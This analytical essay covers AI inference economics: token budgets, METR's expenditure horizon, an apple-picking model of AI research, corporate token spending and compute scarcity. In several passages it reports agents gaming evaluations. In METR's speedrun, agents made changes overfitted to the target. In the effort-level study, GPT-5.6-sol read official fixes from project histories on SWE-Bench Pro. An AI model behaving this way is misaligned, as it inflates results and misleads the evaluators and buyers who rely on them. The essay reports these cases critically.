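Neither analysis covers the current generation of models. The newest model in Ord's main chart was GPT-5, and the reply dates from around the time of GPT-5.4. A cost ratio that stayed flat while horizons grew from minutes to hours may have changed as they grew to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured. On such long tasks, agents re-read more old text, and each failure can waste much more money.

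METR could settle much of this by publishing what each run cost, whether or not it succeeded. Rein said in the AXRP interview that cost wasn't yet METR's biggest concern, because agents were still so much cheaper than people. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive, and said it would then be very important to measure success rates at different costs. The research notes METR listed up to mid-November 2026 don't describe such a breakdown for its time-horizon runs. Ord commented on a draft of the reply but doesn't appear to have published a response to it.

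METR has published newer cost data for a different kind of work, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. That is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same problem, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. Because an agent can keep spending on open-ended work like this long after its progress has slowed, METR compares agents with people by expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people make equal progress.

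## Whether performance keeps rising at very large budgets

Most published tests limit agents to far less than the $10,000 that METR allowed. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, is usually run with a limit of about 64,000 tokens per question, which costs well under a dollar. Such tests understate what current models can do if scores would keep rising with more tokens, but if scores level off early, a bigger budget is wasted however cheap tokens become.

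### Raising the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and added earlier data from two sets of cybersecurity tasks, bringing the total to 12 models. All ran in nearly the same simple harness, which summarised old text when the context grew too long.

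An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the agent was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. The table combines both kinds of run and averages across the six models. Its last column converts each gain to a common scale by assuming log-linear returns.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
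|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

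McFadyen and colleagues say that raising budgets beyond the usual level gains little on either software benchmark. They reached that conclusion about TerminalBench mostly because they raised its budget by only 37%. Its scores were rising faster per tenfold increase in budget than those on Humanity's Last Exam.

A curve counted as flat if, near the limit, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the shorter cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving. That benchmark had only 12 problems, though, so its average gain is between one and two extra problems per model.

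On HealthBench, every model reached its plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools for testing their replies. In half of the runs they received each reply's score, but even then the larger budget added only about half a point. They may have lacked knowledge that reasoning couldn't supply. Or GPT-4o-mini, the small model that graded the replies, may have been unable to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

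All these scores are based on each run's best answer, even if the agent later replaced it, so they somewhat overstate the results for a user who doesn't know which answer is best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct answer once they had it.

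### What newer models do with a larger budget

Bigger budgets help newer models more. AISI estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate on its shorter cybersecurity tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the best models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. The trend across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a doubling that seems to take five months at 2.5 million tokens takes about three at 50 million.

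A 20-fold increase in the token budget therefore lengthened the horizon sevenfold. The budget per hour of horizon nearly tripled, from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million, so by this rough measure the work became more expensive relative to a person's. It still cost much less than a person's. At $1 per million tokens, the larger budget costs $50, while 14 hours of a person's time at $100 an hour costs $1,400. Even at $5 per million tokens, the budget would cost only 18% as much as the person's time. These figures probably overstate the cost of a typical success, because many runs finish well below the cap.

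Budgets can go much higher on long projects. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On work that would take a human engineer weeks, a recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. At $1 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $1,000, about the same as ten hours of the engineer's time.

Noam Brown, who helped develop o1 at OpenAI, argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that results like these undermine the usual practice of reporting capability as a single score. Longer reasoning, harnesses and groups of agents keep raising performance as inference compute grows, he says, so single scores obscure both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. If he is right, nobody has measured the ceilings of current models. He proposes that evaluators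 publish curves of performance against compute, and that developers' safety policies account for realistic high-compute use.

AISI's results support him on tasks where the curves were still rising at the largest budget tested, but not on HealthBench, where a budget 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. Even where scores would keep rising, further gains may cost more than they are worth. If TerminalBench scores kept rising by 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the next 9 points would take 100 million tokens per attempt and the 9 after that would take a billion. Most of these tasks are far too small to justify that expense.

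### METR's expenditure horizon

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026. If A(x) is the progress an agent makes on a problem with a budget of x dollars, and H(x) is the progress people make with the same budget, then

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x)

The budget includes tokens, labour and any computation spent on experiments. Unlike a time horizon, the measure uses the whole curve, so the result doesn't depend on where an evaluator stops the agent. It also suits work that can always be improved, where any pass mark would be arbitrary.

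In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as possible. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent about 24 hours on each of six improvements that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model's estimates from the contest records, adjusting them upward because they were lower than the contributors' own. The adjusted estimates gave about 16 hours per 1%, which METR used to calculate a cost of about $2,500 per 1%.

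METR's six agents started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each had 32 GPUs and five days to spend its $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retimed the final programs, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to about $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speedup of about 1.5%, while the same money spent on human work would buy 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer reviewed both models' changes and would have accepted those responsible for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes worked only because the agents had fitted them too closely to the exact target.

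The agents did have some disadvantages. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its harness encouraged wasteful experiments, but doubts that a more economical one would have raised the final speedup much. Cheaper tokens would have helped even less, since free tokens would have cut the cost of a typical run by at most about 30%. The March record also included some improvements that other agents had already made, which left fewer easy ones to find.

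The horizons depend heavily on the human estimate. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if people need $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. METR's figure is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out other people's research that contributors used and months of casual thinking about the problem. The ranking of the two best models was also less stable than their lead over the older ones. The runs are therefore good evidence that these agents found little to improve, but much weaker evidence of the exact budget at which a person becomes better value for money.

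When researchers recreated a two-week programming competition from 2022, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had also largely levelled off after 24 hours, although a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. The best human contestants kept improving for days and finished well ahead.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple explanation for why agents lead at small budgets and lose at large ones. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low branches, while a person picks more slowly and can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

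share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high branches, where spending on the agent has no effect.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 40 of them. For each $1,000 spent, the agent picks 63% of the apples left within its reach, while people pick about 10% of all the apples left on the tree.

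| Budget | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

The expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. Running the agent again for another $5,000 adds less than one apple, because hardly any are left within the agent's reach. An agent can therefore match one person working for a week, but running it twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth of work.

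The best use of a larger budget is to pay for the agent first and then for people. In this example, a buyer with $10,000 should switch to people after spending about $1,800 on the agent. The combination picks 71 apples, compared with 63 for people alone and 40 for the agent alone.

Making the agent cheaper barely changes the horizon. If token prices fell by 90%, the agent would pick its 40 apples for a tenth of the money, but it would still plateau at 40. People would still overtake it at just over $5,000, because that is the budget at which they pick 40 themselves. If a new model could pick 60 apples, the horizon would rise to about $9,200.

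Cunningham and Shetty's model also predicts that each new generation of agents gives a one-time gain on a problem. The new agents find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, and then progress depends on people again. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother than this, since developers release models often and human discoveries give agents new things to work on. Gains continue as long as each new generation can find improvements that the last one couldn't. If an agent could find every possible improvement and still worked faster than people, they would never overtake it, and the expenditure horizon would stop being a useful measure.

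Some evidence beyond METR's runs also supports this picture. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to his program for training a small language model. It found about 20 that worked, for a total improvement of about 11%. These were real gains that he had missed, but most were adjustments to existing settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, a human contributor invented a training method called Muon that cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

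But the model defines a low apple as any improvement that an agent can find, so it can't be used to predict where a plateau will come. It also assumes that finding one improvement never leads to the next. Cunningham and Shetty very loosely estimated that the best agents at the time could do the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional optimisation work. The important question is how fast λ rises, and some newer results bear on that.

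### What newer models have done

Kinniment and colleagues reported that, by November 2026, public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research. This is compatible with the NanoGPT result because METR mostly measures models against people who are new to each task, whereas NanoGPT contestants had already spent an estimated 1,650 hours finding improvements. An agent can beat a newcomer on a new problem and still add little to a program that experts have worked on for two years. The newest models in the NanoGPT runs were also several releases old by November.

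The best evidence that models can reach results that people had not comes from mathematics. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit-distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the largest possible number grows only very slightly faster than n. The model proved that there is a fixed δ > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

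The proof relied on algebraic number theory, which few would have expected to help with a question about points in a plane. Specialists already knew the tools, but in nearly 80 years of work on the problem, people had not used them this way. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies.

After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem with different amounts of inference compute and published their success rates as a curve. Because the curve covers a single problem, it measures how much extra compute raises the chance of finding this proof, whereas a benchmark's curve can rise just because larger budgets let models solve harder tasks. OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it, so the curve can't show how much compute an unsolved problem would need, or whether any amount would be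 enough.

This success is weak evidence of the typical return on a large budget, because failed runs get much less attention. OpenAI's model solved the unit-distance problem while working through a collection of Erdős's problems. Earlier in the year, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about fifty of these and that about six hundred remained. He expected the next big advance in AI models to bring a few more within reach, roughly as the apple-picking model predicts.

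The comparison also depends on how quickly people are making progress. NanoGPT contestants kept finding improvements at a fairly steady cost, so an agent that stalled soon fell behind. On the unit-distance problem, the best known construction had hardly changed since 1946, and nobody could say how much human work a solution would take. An agent could therefore spend a very large sum on that problem and still be more cost-effective than people.

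### Cheap checks and new strategies

How much an agent gains from a larger budget depends partly on how easily it can check its work. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more answers on Humanity's Last Exam raised success by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points without it. Feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, where models had tools and could check some of their own work.

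More tokens help an agent think of candidate solutions, but they don't make those candidates cheaper to test. A computer can check a formal proof for very little money. Checking a change to NanoGPT takes several training runs, because random variation can easily hide a speedup of a fraction of a percent. Testing a new training method on a full-size model can cost millions of dollars.

Recent models still do worse than people on tasks where even people have trouble judging success. METR's November tests included scoring philosophical arguments, and models fell short of human performance, Newsroom America reports.

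Being able to check answers easily is not enough if the agent keeps trying the same one. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly all the runs that failed despite feedback ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. Less than 1% of these failures came from running out of tokens. On TerminalBench the share was about 39%, which fits the finding that scores there were still rising at the token limit.

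*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 1,338 runs in which agents had ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but hardly ever reconsidered their overall approach. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%) involved a change of strategy, such as switching from imitating examples to reinforcement learning.

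In experiments with Claude Opus 4.6, Lim and colleagues gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose problems. With these additions, it used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens. On simple maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens helped the small model answer one more problem correctly, which is within normal variation.

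The small model's size doesn't explain this result, because the version its developer trained solved a third of the AIME problems, while the agent's best versions solved very few. Cost doesn't explain it either, since 14 million tokens cost $70 even at $5 per million. The agent accepted all 22 of its adviser's suggestions for improving its current approach and none of the 21 for switching to a different one. In one run it wrote a reinforcement learning program but never launched it.

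When a person told the agent to switch strategies halfway through, it scored up to 17 points higher than when it continued from the same point with the same remaining budget. The agent could carry out the other strategy but didn't try it without being told. This may be less true of newer models. Lim and colleagues left out Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, among others, because their results varied too much between runs or the models had been trained on the test questions.

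Restarting may get around the problem with little extra compute. Agents began about 23% of runs with something other than their favourite strategy, whereas they tried something else in only 2.1% of later steps within a run. Some of that difference probably comes from the variety of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues' results also suggest that restarts are not a general solution. Dividing the same budget among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success by 19 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget than older ones, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

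People can supply the change of direction instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Agents working alone tend to stall on this kind of optimisation work, but participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task and had no group working without AI.

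## What buyers will pay, and whether there is enough compute

Spending more on a task makes sense for a buyer only if the extra chance of success is worth more than the extra cost. The right budget therefore depends on how much the result is worth and how fast performance rises with spending.

### The best budget for a task

Suppose success follows the log-linear pattern common in inference scaling:

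P(success) = a + b × ln(x)

Here x is the amount spent in dollars, a is the success rate at $1, and b describes how fast success rises. If a solved task is worth V dollars, the buyer's expected gain is

V × (a + b × ln(x)) − x

One more dollar raises the expected value of the result by V × b / x. The buyer should keep spending as long as this is more than a dollar, so the best budget is

x = b × V

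If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in spending adds about 11.5 percentage points to the success rate. A $100 task then justifies a budget of $5, and a $1 million task justifies $50,000. The table uses a $100 task on which the agent succeeds 40% of the time when $1 is spent.

| Budget | Success rate | Expected gain | Success rate if tokens cost a tenth as much | Expected gain if tokens cost a tenth as much |
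|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | $39 | 52% | $51 |
| $5 | 48% | $43 | 60% | $55 |
| $10 | 52% | $42 | 63% | $53 |
| $50 | 60% | $10 | 71% | $21 |

The best budget stays at $5 when tokens get cheaper. After a tenfold fall in prices, every budget buys ten times as many tokens and success rises by the same 11.5 points at each, so the buyer has no reason to spend more or less than before.

In this model, buyers will pay 100 times more per task only if the task is worth 100 times more. That supports both Ord's doubt that most customers would accept such an increase for the work they already do and Greenblatt's view that budgets can keep rising as tasks get larger. For a buyer who could hire a person instead, V is at most what the person would charge, so the best budget is at most 5% of the human price at any task length. Successful runs in METR's data cost about 3% of the human price, but the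 similarity may be a coincidence because METR chose its token limits to measure ability, not to save money.

The value of b varies a lot between kinds of work. The gains that McFadyen and colleagues measured at large budgets imply a b of about 0.05 on FrontierMath, 0.04 on TerminalBench and 0.0004 on HealthBench. If each task were worth $100, the best budgets would be about $5, $4 and 4 cents.

### Where the formula breaks down

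Cheaper tokens reduce spending once success is nearly certain, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. In the example, the formula reaches 100% at a budget of about $163,000, so no task, however valuable, justifies spending more. If token prices fell by 90%, the formula would reach 100% at $16,300, and the best budget for the $1 million task would drop from $50,000 to that amount.

The formula also assumes that every run uses its whole budget. If a reliable test stops each run as soon as it succeeds, only failed runs reach the spending limit. The best limit is then b × V / (1 − P), where P is the success rate at that limit. For the $100 task, this raises the best limit from $5 to about $10.

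Checking the work costs money too. If a person has to review every attempt, the fixed cost of the review doesn't change the best token budget, but it can make the task not worth giving to an agent. Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, gave a rule of thumb in a talk covered by Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, the agent can pay off once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At $100 an hour, each check costs $10, and adding $5 of tokens per attempt raises the threshold to 15%.

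If each uncaught failure does D dollars of damage, the best budget rises to b × (V + D), because avoiding a failure is worth more. For a $100 task with $400 of damage per failure, the best budget is $25 per attempt, which gives a success rate of 56%. Even at that budget, the buyer loses about $145 per attempt on average, so the buyer should not use the agent without a way to catch its mistakes.

### How companies changed course in 2026

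Few companies calculated budgets this way. In the spring, many technology firms treated heavy token use as a sign of a good employee. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, Associated Press). Amazon ranked employees by token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

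*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reported in April that Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the year. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that his team's compute cost far more than its employees did. By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, and Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). The businesses that used AI most heavily were spending around $7,500 per employee each month.

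Uber's cap still allows a lot of use. At $120 an hour, $1,500 pays for 12.5 hours of an engineer's time, or about 8% of a working month. So $1,500 of tokens pays for itself if it saves more time than that. An Uber executive had said the productivity gains weren't clear compared with the cost.

By late July, companies were looking for cheaper models and for software that automatically sends easy requests to them. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told O'Brien that her large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, or $4 million a month in total. If that doubled every two months, each developer would be using $12,800 a month after a year, so companies had to slow the growth at some point. Some could also switch to cheaper suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before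 IPO* (2026) quotes one chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

Some companies were still tightening their limits in the autumn. From 1 October, the consulting firm Accenture paid centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month and charged anything above that to a project, according to *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026). Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit on access. It had earlier found that fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for most of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. Cohen estimates that an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month, so limits like these mainly affect people who run agents.

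Buyers' total spending kept rising, at least at Anthropic. In its filing to go public, the company reported revenue of $17.0 billion for July to September, up 47% from the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth had been 144% the quarter before. Without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, growth would still have been only about 52%. Caps and cheaper rivals may explain some of the slowdown, though such rapid growth was also bound to get harder as the company got larger.

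Existing customers account for much of Anthropic's revenue growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a given group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers also don't seem to be waiting for new abilities to get cheap. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue came from models no more than six months old. But some customers may have switched to each new model without paying more per token.

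### Why bills rise while prices fall

A company's total bill is

number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

If the price per token falls by 80% while companies use five times as many tokens per task and attempt six times as many tasks, the bill rises sixfold. Hämäläinen described this pattern in his talk, saying that a given level of capability had become far cheaper since GPT-4 came out in 2023, but that businesses were asking agents to do much more work.

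The best-budget formula helps to explain why. A fall in token prices leaves spending per task unchanged but makes more tasks worth attempting. Suppose b is still 0.05 and a is zero, meaning that the agent has almost no chance of success for $1. Using the agent is then profitable only on tasks worth more than about $54. If token prices fall tenfold, that threshold falls to about $5.40.

AI can cost less than the human work it replaces even when a team spends more on compute than on salaries. Catanzaro compared his team's compute costs with the pay of the people directing that compute, but the relevant comparison is with the cost of having people do the same work. Suppose ten engineers together earn $200,000 a month and spend $300,000 a month on agents. If an agent's expected cost per success is 6% of the human price, as in one of the earlier examples, the agents' work would have cost $5 million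 if people had done it. Catanzaro's team also does AI research, so some of its compute may have gone into training and experiments that extra employees couldn't replace.

But a large bill doesn't mean the work was worth doing, either. Vincent Gusdorf of Moody's Ratings told O'Brien that AI makes it very easy to create something you don't need. If the company would have chosen to pay for only a twentieth of that $5 million of work, it spent $300,000 to get $250,000 of value.

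Comparing the full cost of a finished piece of work is more useful. Cohen describes a company that was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees with no experience of building websites made one in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $100 an hour, their 72 hours would cost $7,200, far more than the tokens, but the total would still be about an eighth of the quote. This is a single success that Cohen chose to support an argument against limiting AI use, and another agency might have charged much less.

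### What higher effort settings buy

Buyers often control their spending through a model's reasoning-effort setting. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (October 2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested eight models at different settings on a maths competition, a science test and two sets of agent tasks. They call reasoning effort a credence good, meaning that buyers can't tell how much of it they needed even after they receive it. For example, if an agent succeeds at the highest setting, the user doesn't learn whether a lower one would have been enough.

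A lower effort setting would often have been enough. On bug reports from SWE-Bench Pro that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the top setting. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from about 15 to 28, so the agent re-read a longer history more times. Across all the models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that didn't need it.

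Turning reasoning off could also cost more. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the work cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort.

Agents usually solved more tasks overall at higher effort settings, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower ones. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five at the top setting that it had failed at the high setting, and failed eight that it had solved. These losses don't prove that extra reasoning did harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. In a separate test with four runs, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

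Part of the apparent gain from higher effort came from looking up the answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include each software project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the top setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the top setting fell from 77% to 59%. A buyer who estimated b from the original scores could therefore spend too much.

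Models couldn't reliably choose the right effort setting from a description of the task. It worked better to start the agent at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if it failed a check. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%, compared with always using the top setting. All eight models solved more of these tasks this way, but costs rose for four of them. The method also has an advantage over a single run because it gets a second attempt when the benchmark's own grader rejects the first, and many buyers have no such check.

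Sun and colleagues also counted the time users spend waiting, which they valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-terra on the command-line tasks, waiting accounted for more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. If waiting is 80% of the cost, making tokens 90% cheaper cuts the total by only 18%. In the earlier example, success at the best budget would then rise by about one percentage point instead of 11.5. Faster models would help much more. But this calculation assumes that the user has nothing else to do while the agent works, which is less likely when a run takes hours.

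### Whether prices cover costs

Landymore suggested in June that tokens might never be as cheap again, because providers were subsidising them to win customers. Anthropic's accounts don't support this for the company as a whole. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the company's compute costs for the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra, a research firm, gives them for the third.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
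|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Sacra points out that the compute figures include more than the cost of serving customers, so they don't give the profit margin on each request. They do show that Anthropic spent at most 58 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The operating loss included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

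This is an average, so Anthropic could still be losing money on some customers, such as subscribers who use far more than their monthly fee covers. Its accounts also don't show whether its competitors cover their costs.

Anthropic seems to have made a profit on serving customers in 2025, even though the company as a whole lost a lot of money. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on inference, a gross margin of 40%. It spent another $4.1 billion on training, which turned that profit into a loss.

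The current margin may be much higher, at 85%, according to the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, that cost was about $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. This would be little more than a quarter of the compute bill for those months, and most of the rest presumably went to research and training. The 40% and 85% figures may not count the same costs, so part of the increase could be due to accounting.

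A provider's margin determines how far competition can push down its prices before it loses money on every request. With a 40% margin, it can cut prices by up to 40%, and with an 85% margin, by up to 85%. But prices that only cover the cost of serving requests leave nothing for training the next model, so if they stayed that low, progress would eventually slow unless investors paid for the training.

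### Scarce compute

Prices also depend on how much computing capacity is available. If buyers follow the best-budget formula, they spend b × V on each task whatever tokens cost. With a fixed number of chips, the price at which supply meets demand is

price per token = (number of tasks × b × V) / tokens the chips can produce

When better software lets the same chips produce ten times as many tokens, the price per token falls by 90% if the number of tasks stays the same, by 80% if it doubles, and not at all if it rises tenfold. Rapid growth in demand could therefore keep token prices from falling even as models and software become more efficient. The cost of a given result could then fall only if newer models needed fewer tokens for it.

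Shortages are already raising providers' costs. In a filing quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. If short-term compute cost 50% more, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts. Most of the extra cost seems to have come out of Anthropic's margin so far, since the company was still cutting its prices.

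Providers can also ration their compute. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic limited usage during peak hours, and OpenAI responded by offering to double its own usage limits. A provider may lose customers this way if it buys too little compute. Buying too much could put it out of business, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against that risk.

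Anthropic has since committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this falls due between October 2026 and September 2027, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months, though some of the commitments may be for equipment whose cost it can spread over several years. Customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that a slowdown in demand would therefore put heavy pressure on margins.

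Contracted computing capacity may arrive late. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes it from data centres that have power and permits and are already running. Local opposition, slow connections to the electricity grid and construction problems can delay a project. A delay would force Anthropic to limit usage, turn away new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. About $214 billion of its commitments also depend on conditions such as partners raising money, finishing their facilities or getting approval from regulators.

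Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the first limit on compute growth at the leading developers. These developers can also take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But to get more, OpenAI would have to outbid other users, which would raise the price for everyone.

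A developer that can't get more chips has to choose between serving customers and training. If it uses 60% of its compute for training and 40% for inference, roughly Anthropic's split by cost in 2025, doubling inference cuts training's share to 20%. Scheduling training around peak hours helps a little, and Axios reports that Anthropic does this to reduce costs. Beyond that, each additional token for a customer takes compute away from the next model, although the revenue can help pay for more chips later.
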